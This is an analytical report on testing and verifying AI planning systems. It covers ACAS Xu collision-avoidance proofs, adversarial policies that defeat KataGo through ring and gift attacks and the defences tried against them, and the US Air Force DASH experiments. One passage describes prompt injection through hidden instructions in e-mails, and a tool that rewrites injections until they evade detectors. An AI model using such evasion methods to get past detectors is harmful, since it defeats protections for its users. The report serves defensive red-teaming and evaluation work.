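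For an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", the researchers calculated the path of a pilot who only just obeyed it, then used that path to find the positions in which an intruder would never come too close. They confirmed that the advisory was safe in those positions with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The proof covered all speeds and reaction times within their model, so checking an entry in the table took only a short calculation. This let them check all 648.6 billion points of the table's grid, apart from one recently added advisory.

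If pilots took three seconds to react, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no safe advisory available. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory could lead to a near collision even though a safer one existed.

In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If both maintain their rates, the aircraft will be about 1,000 feet above the intruder by then. But the advisory in the table is not to climb. The aircraft levels off about 155 feet above its starting height, and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of it. Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

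Many of the 15 billion points were probably harmless. The model assumed that a pilot would follow one advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and would often have corrected a bad one. The comparison also left out adjustments that the system makes in flight, such as those near the ground.

The study could also miss dangers because it assumed that the intruder flew straight and checked only points on the grid. Between grid points, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points, so it can issue an advisory that is not the best at any of them.

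### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A network can satisfy a property at every step and still cause a collision. For example, a network that always orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead could alternate between left and right turns every second, and the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list this cumulative effect of many decisions among the main challenges in verifying such systems.

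A closed-loop check follows the system after each advisory, as the aircraft moves, the inputs change, and the network computes the next advisory. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, ran this check on the 45 networks. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, so weather or pilot error could not explain a failure.

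They began with every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time, looking for earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advisories that led there. If the search reached a distance of ten nautical miles, where the system first becomes active, they had found an encounter that the system failed to resolve. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite. They could then run a network at each grid point without reasoning about its hidden units.

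The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without rounding, the original networks also let the aircraft collide. In one encounter, a faster intruder approached from behind while the aircraft was already moving out of its way, and the networks turned the aircraft back into its path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These are the same direction, but the network's bearing input jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

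The researchers proved the system safe when the aircraft carrying it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision. The proof applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, so anyone relying on the proof would have to fly that version.

For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million, the number used in the earlier tests. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the vertical gap closing, the average was 0.07, so about 14 in 15 batches would contain no collisions. By the 3/n rule, a batch with no collisions puts the failure rate below two in a million, and the true rate was about one in 21 million. That bound would be correct, but it would offer little protection against an opponent who knew which encounter leads to a collision and flew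 it deliberately.

The earlier simulations had instead compared the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure by preventing many collisions, even if it causes a few new ones.

These results concern an early prototype, and some of the faults look repairable, for example by making the system start its turns at a greater distance. But closed-loop proof remains difficult. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems, and notes that most research still checks networks in isolation. One of the problems is a simplified version of ACAS X whose networks each have three inputs and 100 hidden units. Another asks whether a car will avoid the one ahead for five seconds, with the starting speed of each car known to within 0.2 metres per second.

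### Writing the property for a battle plan

An air staff that wanted similar proofs would first need a model of the enemy. Bak and Tran assumed the intruder flew straight, and they point out that no system could guarantee safety against a faster intruder that was trying to collide. Military planners face opponents who intend harm, so a proof that assumes a fixed enemy route covers only that route.

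The number of inputs would be a further obstacle. Halving the grid spacing multiplies the number of cells by 32 for five inputs (two position coordinates, two speeds and a heading), and would multiply it by about a million for 20. Tools that reason about a network's units avoid this growth, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units.

Faster computers would not help researchers word the property they want to prove. The ACAS Xu researchers could define a collision in feet, yet 35 networks harmlessly violated one of the properties they wrote. There is no agreed formal definition of a good battle plan. The officers who graded CADET's plans often disagreed about the same plan, and a commander may reasonably accept heavy losses in one battle to win the next.

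Supporters of formal methods can reply that a staff doesn't need to define a good plan to rule out some very bad ones. The staff could require that no aircraft fly within range of a friendly battery that has not cleared it, that every aircraft keep enough fuel to return, and that no weapon be aimed at a protected site. Each of these rules compares a few quantities, and a proof would cover combinations that no tester had thought of. Even where a proof about the whole planner isn't feasible, a plan validator can check each finished plan against the same rules.

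Jeannin and colleagues similarly proposed that the designers of ACAS X could penalise unsafe advisories while computing the table, or add an in-flight check that replaces an unsafe advisory with a safe one. This is a strong argument for limits that people can state exactly. A staff would still have to decide what the planner should do when no plan satisfies every rule, just as ACAS X must choose an advisory when two aircraft are too close for any manoeuvre to separate them.

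## The opponent that beat superhuman Go programs

Bak and Tran had to search for the rare encounters in which ACAS Xu turned an aircraft into a collision, because random simulations almost never produced them. An enemy could run the same kind of search against a military planner. In 2022, researchers ran one against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained an adversarial policy, an opponent designed to find situations in which a particular system fails. It beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, even though human amateurs could beat it.

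### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. There are about 10^172 possible positions.

KataGo plans by searching ahead, much as Remote Agent's planner did, but it uses a neural network instead of hand-written heuristics. The network ranks the possible moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program follows the most promising lines of play and evaluates the positions they lead to. Each step of this search is called a visit. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

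The network learned through self-play, improving by playing huge numbers of games against itself. This could reasonably be expected to produce a program without glaring weaknesses, because every training game had an opponent trying to win and, in theory, an idealised form of self-play reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Go also limits what an attacker can do, because both players see the whole board and can only place a stone or pass. KataGo's code and networks are public, so other researchers can repeat the experiments.

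### Training against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze one copy of KataGo, so that it stopped learning, and trained a second program to beat it. The second program started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This required the researchers to enter positions into the network and read its outputs, but not to see its weights.

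A program that starts by playing at random would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they moved it to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It tricked a version of KataGo that played without search into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. A new attacker, trained against the repaired version, found a different weakness.

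This second attacker coaxes KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo rates its own chance of winning at over 99%, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
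| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the last two figures could each be off by more than ten percentage points. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so no player could rely on such a deep search as a defence. Training the attacker took about 2,223 days of graphics processor time, or about three weeks on a hundred processors, which is 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

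Wang, a novice at Go, beat the attacker convincingly, according to the project's page *Human games*. The attacker was at a disadvantage in that game because it predicted his moves as if he were a weak version of KataGo. Even so, the three results form a circle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacker. A single rating of playing strength cannot represent this, however carefully it is measured.

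People could also learn the attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the ring against four more Go programs. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, whereas a person could adapt the idea to a new opponent.

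### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring was forming. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang's team then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring.

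In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups. Tseng's team therefore trained a new Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans at 32,768 visits.

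The researchers tested each defence by training attackers specifically against it.

| Defence | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring and gift positions in training (May 2024) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
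| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Fresh ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones without gaining anything in return, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The attack needed 6% of the computing used for the network it beat, and the new attack on the nine-round defence needed less than 5%. *Beyond the Board*, the team's plain-language summary, reports that the retrained attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 visits.

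The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, and worked almost perfectly against the attacks they were trained on. But KataGo lost again to new rings that differed only slightly from the old ones in size, position, or the stones inside them. Its network had apparently learned to recognise particular examples, whereas a person who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to the next.

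Because the transformer also failed, the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots, so training doesn't reward either side for building a ring and exploiting it. This explanation fits the evidence, but the team did not test it by training a program in another way.

### Defences tried since then

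*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The team tested it against Wang's attacker, playing 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat an ordinary network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24% of the time. This is a large improvement, but nobody retrained the attacker to beat the mixed network, and the defences that Tseng's team broke had also done well against old attackers.

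Another approach is to train a program against a varied group of opponents instead of just itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in a different two-player game and reports that they generally made programs harder to exploit. However, an opponent trained against any one of these programs still learned to beat it more than half the time.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a new attacker against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. Its strength in ordinary play is better documented. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, because humans cannot beat AI in an even game, as he told Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The match helps estimate how far KataGo is ahead of the best human, but not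 how it would do against a new ring.

### Why an average does not limit the worst case

Suppose that a planner fails in 1% of situations drawn at random. Let P(s) be how often situation s occurs in the tests and f(s) the chance that the planner fails in it. The average failure rate is the sum of P(s) × f(s) over all situations. No single term can be larger than the total, so

f(s) ≤ 0.01 / P(s).

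A planner that fails 1% of its tests overall could fail up to a fifth of the time in a situation that makes up 5% of the tests, and every time in one that makes up 1% or less. A staff can therefore rely on the average only in common situations, and an enemy can seek out the rare ones.

The damage then depends on how often the enemy can create a situation in which the planner always fails. If the enemy does this in a share q of operations, and the planner fails 1% of the time otherwise, the overall failure rate is q + (1 − q) × 0.01. This rate is 50.5% when q is one half and 90.1% when q is nine-tenths. The planner's original test result is still correct for situations drawn at random.

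Tests against a fixed set of opponents have the same problem. A program that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will break even against opponents who choose at random, and no strategy can do better against them, but it will lose every round to an opponent who notices the pattern. Researchers call the loss to the best possible opponent exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates it exactly for small games and warns that fixed opponents can reward brittle programs. Go is far too large for that calculation, so a trained attacker's results show only that the worst case is at least that bad. The same limit applies to the simulated enemies that staffs use to check plans.

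*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares random and deliberate disruption more directly. Programs that had learned small card games lost some of their available moves, either at random or by an adversary's choice. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. These games are tiny, and the trend may not continue in larger ones. But the result suggests that closing a random runway in an exercise could greatly understate the harm from an enemy who picks which runway to bomb.

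### What an enemy would need

Wang's team had a copy of KataGo, could play unlimited practice games against it, and controlled half the moves. An enemy would need similar advantages to defeat a military planning system the same way.

The copy does not have to be exact, since people used the ring attack from KataGo against programs whose code they had never seen. An enemy might get one by stealing a planner, buying a commercial product built on the same model, or training an imitation from observed operations. The automated attack's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that a rough copy would be much less useful to an automated attacker than to a person who understood the weakness.

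The number of trials matters because rare failures take time to find. If 1% of situations cause a failure, an enemy who tries situations at random has a 95% chance of finding one within 300 attempts, by the 3/n rule. If only one situation in a million causes a failure, the enemy needs about three million attempts. With a copy of the system and a hundred computers, the enemy could run them in seven months at ten minutes each. An enemy who has no copy and can observe one air operation a day would need ten months for the first 300. Training the attacker speeds up the search because it learns from each attempt.

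The enemy must also be able to create the situation in which the planner fails. In Go, an attacker can place a stone on any empty point. In a war, the enemy can move its own missiles and jam radios, but it cannot choose the weather or the number of aircraft on the other side. If a planner fails only when a tanker breaks down in fog, the enemy may be unable to cause that failure deliberately, though it will sometimes happen by chance.

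### Deception and corrupted inputs

Military planning involves hidden information on both sides. The enemy usually cannot see the plan or everything that went into it, so it is harder for the enemy to tell whether a trick worked. The planner does not see the true situation, whereas KataGo had the exact position of every stone and still lost.

False sensor data can defeat a planner that has no faults. Suppose an enemy places ten decoy radars among five real ones. If the planner treats all fifteen alike and has aircraft for only five strikes, it will hit fewer than two real radars on average. A plan validator that received the same false data would approve the plan.

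An enemy may also tamper with messages or databases. The closest recent evidence comes from AI assistants that read e-mails and web pages in which an attacker has hidden instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that rewrites such instructions until they get past the defence in place. If the defender trains a detector on the new versions, the program starts again against that detector. The defences that held up best restricted where the assistant could take each piece of information from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A staff could likewise accept target coordinates only from a controlled database, never from the text of a message, but this would not help if the enemy had altered the database.

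War offers fewer repetitions than Go. This helps the defender if the enemy has no copy of the planner to practise against, but it also limits how much the defender can learn. KataGo's developers could study thousands of lost games, while a military staff might see one failed operation and not know whether the planner, the intelligence or bad luck was responsible. The enemy can also keep adapting after the planner enters service.

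### RAND's comparison of mission planners

Learned planners of this kind have been tried on military problems. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a study by the research institute RAND, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of planning a route for a group of aircraft through enemy air defences. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The other was operations research, which states the problem as equations and calculates the best solution.

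The learned planners typically produced worse routes. This did not surprise the researchers, because operations research is designed for such well-defined problems. But its solution applies only to the problem as stated. If a new missile battery appears during the flight, the calculation has to start again, while a learned policy can suggest a new route in seconds. Scholl and colleagues therefore recommended learned planners for rapid rerouting of uncrewed aircraft, with operators judging the results. Operators could use the quick suggestion first and work out a better plan with their usual methods.

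They also warned that reinforcement learning depends on experience and on knowledge of the task. Someone has to write the score that the program learns to maximise, and a specialist who does not know mission planning may not notice that the program is behaving badly.

RAND found that learned planners can be more robust to changes in the environment. The Go results raise a different worry, because the enemy controls some of those changes, such as when a battery suddenly switches on its radar. An enemy that knew how the policy reacted could use one radar to steer aircraft towards missiles it had kept hidden. To test for this, RAND's kind of simulation would need an opponent trained against the policy, as well as threats that appear at random.

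### Red teams, secrecy and varied planners

Defenders can reply that a military system doesn't have to be unbeatable, as long as defeating it takes more resources than the enemy can spare. Several measures increase the resources needed.

A red team, a group that plays the enemy during testing, can find weaknesses before a real enemy does. According to the project's page *Adversarial policies in Go*, defending against any fixed attack was quick and easy, so developers can probably repair any weakness a red team finds. Automated tools can widen the search. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one that looks for situations in which a game-playing program fails, without training an opponent. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) distinguishes self-play, which seeks the most robust strategy, from a search for every way to beat a given opponent. A red team needs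 the broader search, because KataGo lost to a second ring attack after its developers had repaired its weakness to the first.

Finding the attacks takes more computing than learning to resist them, 18 times as much in the nine-round defence. The enemy's search is similarly demanding, but the enemy can stop after one success, while the red team never knows when it has finished. A red team can still produce a useful result if it records how much computing and access each successful attack required. A finding such as "a team with a copy broke this in three weeks" would be more useful to a commander than a pass mark.

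Secrecy probably helps more in war than it would in Go, because it denies an attacker both a copy of the planner and trial runs against it. But it also keeps out independent testers, and it ends once somebody steals the planner or captures a computer that runs it. In KataGo's case, openness had mixed results. Although many enthusiasts and professionals used the program, it was public for about three years before Wang's team beat it. Once the attack was published, however, others quickly confirmed it and the developers began repairs within weeks.

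Using several planners could be the strongest of these measures if their weaknesses differ. An enemy that prepares a trap for one of three planners, without knowing which the staff will use that day, succeeds a third of the time if only that planner has the weakness, and every time if all three do. The ring worked to some degree on at least six separately developed Go programs and on Tseng's transformer, so buying learned planners from different companies may not add much variety. Pairing a learned planner with an operations research method seems more promising, since RAND found that the two have different strengths, though a false radar in their shared data could still mislead both.

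## The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, several teams of developers wrote planning tools for the same military problems, and the Air Force compared the tools' proposals with those of its own staff. In the third, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human staff's. The Air Force has published little about how it reached such figures, and its public accounts do not show how often the staff noticed that a tool was wrong.

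### How the sprints worked

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, hosted the sprints. It held them at unclassified sites in Las Vegas so that companies without access to secret networks could take part. The operators were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the experiments ran. The battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools while the developers watched. The developers had two weeks to write software, try it in similar battles and correct it with the battle managers' help.

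Each sprint covered one kind of decision. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds, 13 of which are part of battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The three it chose for 2025 form a sequence: what to do about an object, which weapon to use, and how to build a course of action around that weapon.

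| | DASH-1 (April) | DASH-2 (July) | DASH-3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which actions to consider, such as attack, rescue or resupply | Which available weapon system best suits a target | Which sequence of actions and supporting forces to use |
| Developers | Four companies and an Air Force team | Six companies and an Air Force team | Six companies and an Air Force team |
| Operators | American and Canadian | American | American, Canadian and British |
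| Claimed speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations 16 times faster | Up to 90% faster |
| Claimed accuracy | Errors on par with humans | Errors on par with humans | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for humans |

Most of these figures come from press releases by Deb Henley of the 505th Command and Control Wing's public affairs office. The releases don't state how many plans were graded, who the graders were, or what made a plan "viable and tactically valid". They also don't state whether the graders were blind to which plans came from a machine, as CADET's judges were. The Air Force asked reporters not to name the companies in DASH-2, and it did not publish a full list of scores for any sprint.

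The purpose of the work explains some of the missing details. The squadron's commander told DefenseScoop that he wanted to show that the process had improved, not that one vendor was better than another. His director of operations said the sprints were unlike a test, which people enter expecting to pass. The results were meant to help the Air Force write requirements for software it might buy later. The missing details matter more when someone cites the figures as evidence that a tool is ready to use.

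### DASH-1 and the meaning of equal error rates

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers with the new tools reached a decision in one-seventh of the time. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, said that machine errors were "on par with human error", which he thought was good for a week of coding.

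The battle managers always fought the first battle without the tools and the second with them. The second battle was similar to the first but not identical, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the tools by giving half the crews the tools in the first battle and the other half in the second.

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* presented the result as more decisions with no loss of quality. That is true of the average decision if Cannon was comparing error rates, but at a constant error rate, more decisions still mean more errors. If a staff proposes 20 solutions and two are wrong, a tool with the same error rate that proposes 60 will produce six wrong ones, and someone has to find them among 60 proposals instead of 20.

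### Two accounts of DASH-2

In the second sprint, the tools matched weapons to targets. The scenario was a conventional air attack on enemy territory, but the available forces included Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, and space and cyber units. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute trial runs in which each tool turned an incoming task into a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking.

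In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiments, told reporters that human staff had produced three COAs in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). The tools were therefore about 400 times faster per COA. But Claude said their COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, and he expected that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

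The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example of a tool that might assign a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without considering that cloud would block the sensor's view. The weapon, aircraft and target each look fine on their own, so a reviewer has to compare the proposal with the forecast to see the problem.

The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, sounds more positive. It reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance after only two weeks of development. In one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

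Both accounts can be right, because human staff also make mistakes. If the staff and the software were each wrong three times in ten, Henley could call them equal and Claude could still say that some of the software's plans would not work. The Air Force never published the human error rate for DASH-2, so "on par" could mean that the software was good or that the staff was struggling with unfamiliar weapons.

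The improvement from 70% to 90% is also a prediction, since nobody has published a rerun with the corrected algorithm. It indicates that most of that tool's errors had one cause, because the change would have removed at least 20 of the 30 percentage points of invalid recommendations. Such a fault is easy to repair once identified, but until then it can invalidate every option for the same problem.

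Some wrong answers came from gaps in the Air Force's data. The squadron's commander told DefenseScoop that the Air Force had not supplied weather variables in some experiments, and that a human would have considered the weather automatically. This was a failure of validation, and a plan validator using the same data would have missed it.

The published speeds don't agree either. By Claude's figures, the machines produced a batch of plans 120 times faster than humans did, whereas Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the Air Force team, gave a factor of 16. According to the official release, the machines also produced 30 times as many options. But at Claude's rate a human staff would produce about 11 COAs an hour, and two of the tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, over 500 times as many. The officials were probably counting different things. A "solution" in DASH-2 may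 have been a single match between a weapon and a target, which is much less than a complete plan.

### The 97% result in DASH-3

The third sprint came closest to full planning. Operators and tools had to plan an airstrike, redirect aircraft whose home base was damaged, gather intelligence on a strange electromagnetic signal, and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced COAs in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Humans typically took about 19 minutes.

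In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund gave several reasons for caution. The Air Force had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and allowed one hour for them. Most participants knew air operations, not space or naval ones, and one was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also put the participants under stress, which does not affect software.

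The data were also unfamiliar to the battle managers, who normally work with classified networks and real performance figures. Getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations. Humans and machines received about 20 pages of material, from the commander's intentions to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Under pressure, the humans forgot or misremembered some of it. The result may mainly show that software is better at recalling new figures, which is useful but is weaker evidence about how it would compare with a staff that has used the real figures for years.

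The company behind the 97% tool had also prepared this material for its software by standardising the data, adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the written passages. The published planning time of under a minute presumably excludes this work. In a war, the figures and the commander's intentions would change, and someone would have to prepare the inputs again, possibly several times a day.

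Organisers introduced weather into the third sprint only by announcing a closed airfield or a delay, so the sprint did not fully test the tools on the kind of error Claude had described after the second.

Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, which Henley's release defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. But 3% of the best tool's plans failed, and some of those should count under that definition. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as invented weapons or places. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the tools' plans as "80% solutions", good starting points that still needed work.

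Building a COA is also only one of the 13 decisions in battle management, and the 97% describes a single decision. If a tool were right 97% of the time at each of the 13, and the errors were independent, it would get all 13 right only 67% of the time, though people could correct some errors between steps. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that he expected them to become parts of a larger system instead of replacing human planners.

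### Why the winner's score is a poor forecast

The 97% is the score of the best tool in the experiment, and the highest of several scores tends to overstate how well that tool will do next time. Suppose six tools each produce a viable plan 85% of the time. If graders judge 20 plans from each, the highest of the six scores will average about 94% by luck. With 1,000 independent plans from each, it will average only about 86%.

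The Air Force has not said how many plans it graded, so outsiders cannot work out how much luck contributed to the 97%. If graders judged 33 plans and rejected one, the true rate could be as low as 84% at the 95% confidence level. A larger number of plans would narrow this range, but plans for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they would narrow it less than the same number of independent plans.

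The winner's score probably reflects more than luck. The tools may have differed in quality, and the winner had carefully prepared data. But a staff that buys another company's tool should not expect 97% from it, and even the winner could do worse with raw data or new problems. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best machine against typical human performance, and the best human crew may have done much better than 48%.

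The Air Force could correct for this by retesting the winner on fresh problems, with inputs that an ordinary staff had prepared. Selection would not inflate the second score. Publishing every tool's score would also help, because a buyer could see whether 97% was typical or exceptional. However, the scenarios came from the Air Force's own specialists, so even this second test would not include situations that an enemy had chosen to defeat the tool.

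### Reviewing 6,000 solutions

The two most productive tools in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Air Force did not say whether the tool with a 70% validity rate was one of these two, but at that rate, about 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be wrong. At one minute per solution, one person would need 100 hours to check all 6,000, and a hundred people would need an hour.

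A tool that produced this many solutions with 97% accuracy would still produce 180 wrong ones. Higher accuracy does not shorten the review, because nobody knows in advance which solutions are wrong.

The tools ranked their options by the commander's intentions and the current situation, so in practice staff could read only the top three for each problem instead of the whole list. That leaves 60 solutions, which one person can review in an hour at a minute each. If the ranking is unrelated to validity, about 18 of the 60 will be wrong. If the errors are also independent, all three top options will be wrong in only 2.7% of problems, about one in 37.

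But the single fault in the 70% tool suggests that errors cluster. A tool without weather data might recommend an infrared weapon first, second and third for every target under cloud. In the extreme case, every option would be wrong for six of the 20 problems (30%), and every option would be right for the other 14.

A ranking can also put faulty plans at the top. Suppose a tool prefers plans with fewer aircraft and sometimes leaves out a tanker that a plan needs. The faulty plan uses one aircraft fewer than the corrected version, so it ranks higher. If 90 of the 300 options had this fault, all three that the staff read could be among them. Testers should therefore measure validity separately for the top few options, since the average over the whole list may hide the problem.

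The other 297 options still have some use. Ohlund compared the tools' output to a large space of possibilities in which commanders execute some and keep the others open as the battle changes. A longer list can also include ideas a staff would have missed. One battle manager in DASH-2 said he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needed to investigate something, although a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. Kott and colleagues saw the same potential in the Army's trial of CADET, because fast planning aids let officers explore unconventional options.

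### How much a human check can catch

The value of human review depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. If a share e of the proposed plans is wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of those without rejecting any good ones, the share of approved plans that are wrong is e(1 − c) / (1 − ec).

| Valid proposals | Wrong among approved plans, no review | Reviewer catches half the errors | Reviewer catches nine in ten |
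|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 97% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

A 97% tool with a mediocre reviewer would do better than a 70% tool with an excellent one. This is a reason to improve the tools first, provided the catch rate stays the same, but it may fall. People tend to accept automated suggestions without checking them enough, known as automation bias, and a reviewer who has just approved 30 good plans in a row may look less closely at the next one.

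The public record of DASH contains opinions about how well operators catch the tools' errors, but no measurements. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance, workload and teamwork in DASH-2, but the Air Force has not published a count of the errors they caught. The accuracy figures cover the tools' recommendations, not the plans that people approved after reviewing them. A Breaking Defense reporter commented that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct, which is plausible but is the reporter's own view.

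Henley's release on DASH-3 reports that the operators' trust in the tools grew as they used them. This would be good news if they were learning which recommendations to trust, but worrying if they had stopped looking for errors, as Patriot crews did when they relied too much on automatic classification. Too little trust is also a problem. The War Zone describes a DARPA test in which a pilot turned off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him.

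To measure the catch rate, testers would have to plant errors deliberately. If they planted 100 and reviewers found 50, the true rate would lie between about 40% and 60%. But to keep errors as rare as they are in a tool that is right 97% of the time, they would have to hide the 100 among some 3,300 plans. At a minute per plan, the review would take about 55 hours. A test with more frequent errors would be quicker, but reviewers would also be more careful.

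There is still a good case that human review can be enough. A commander carries out only a few of the plans on the list, so a staff can check those thoroughly and ignore the rest. By Claude's figures, a staff using the tools could spend five minutes on each of the top three machine plans and still finish before a staff working by hand. Reviewing a plan is usually easier than writing one, and battle managers bring knowledge that a tool may lack. For example, they would normally consider the weather, which some of the tools had left out.

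This argument is strongest when the reviewer knows the subject. In DASH-3, more than half of the operators' own plans were not viable. Someone may recognise a bad plan without being able to write a good one, but an operator who doesn't know how a jammer works will struggle to do either. One battle manager in DASH-2 said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' forces. A staff that used such tools would need specialists from those services to review the parts of the plan involving their forces, and this review would take longer than a minute.

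### The experiments of 2026

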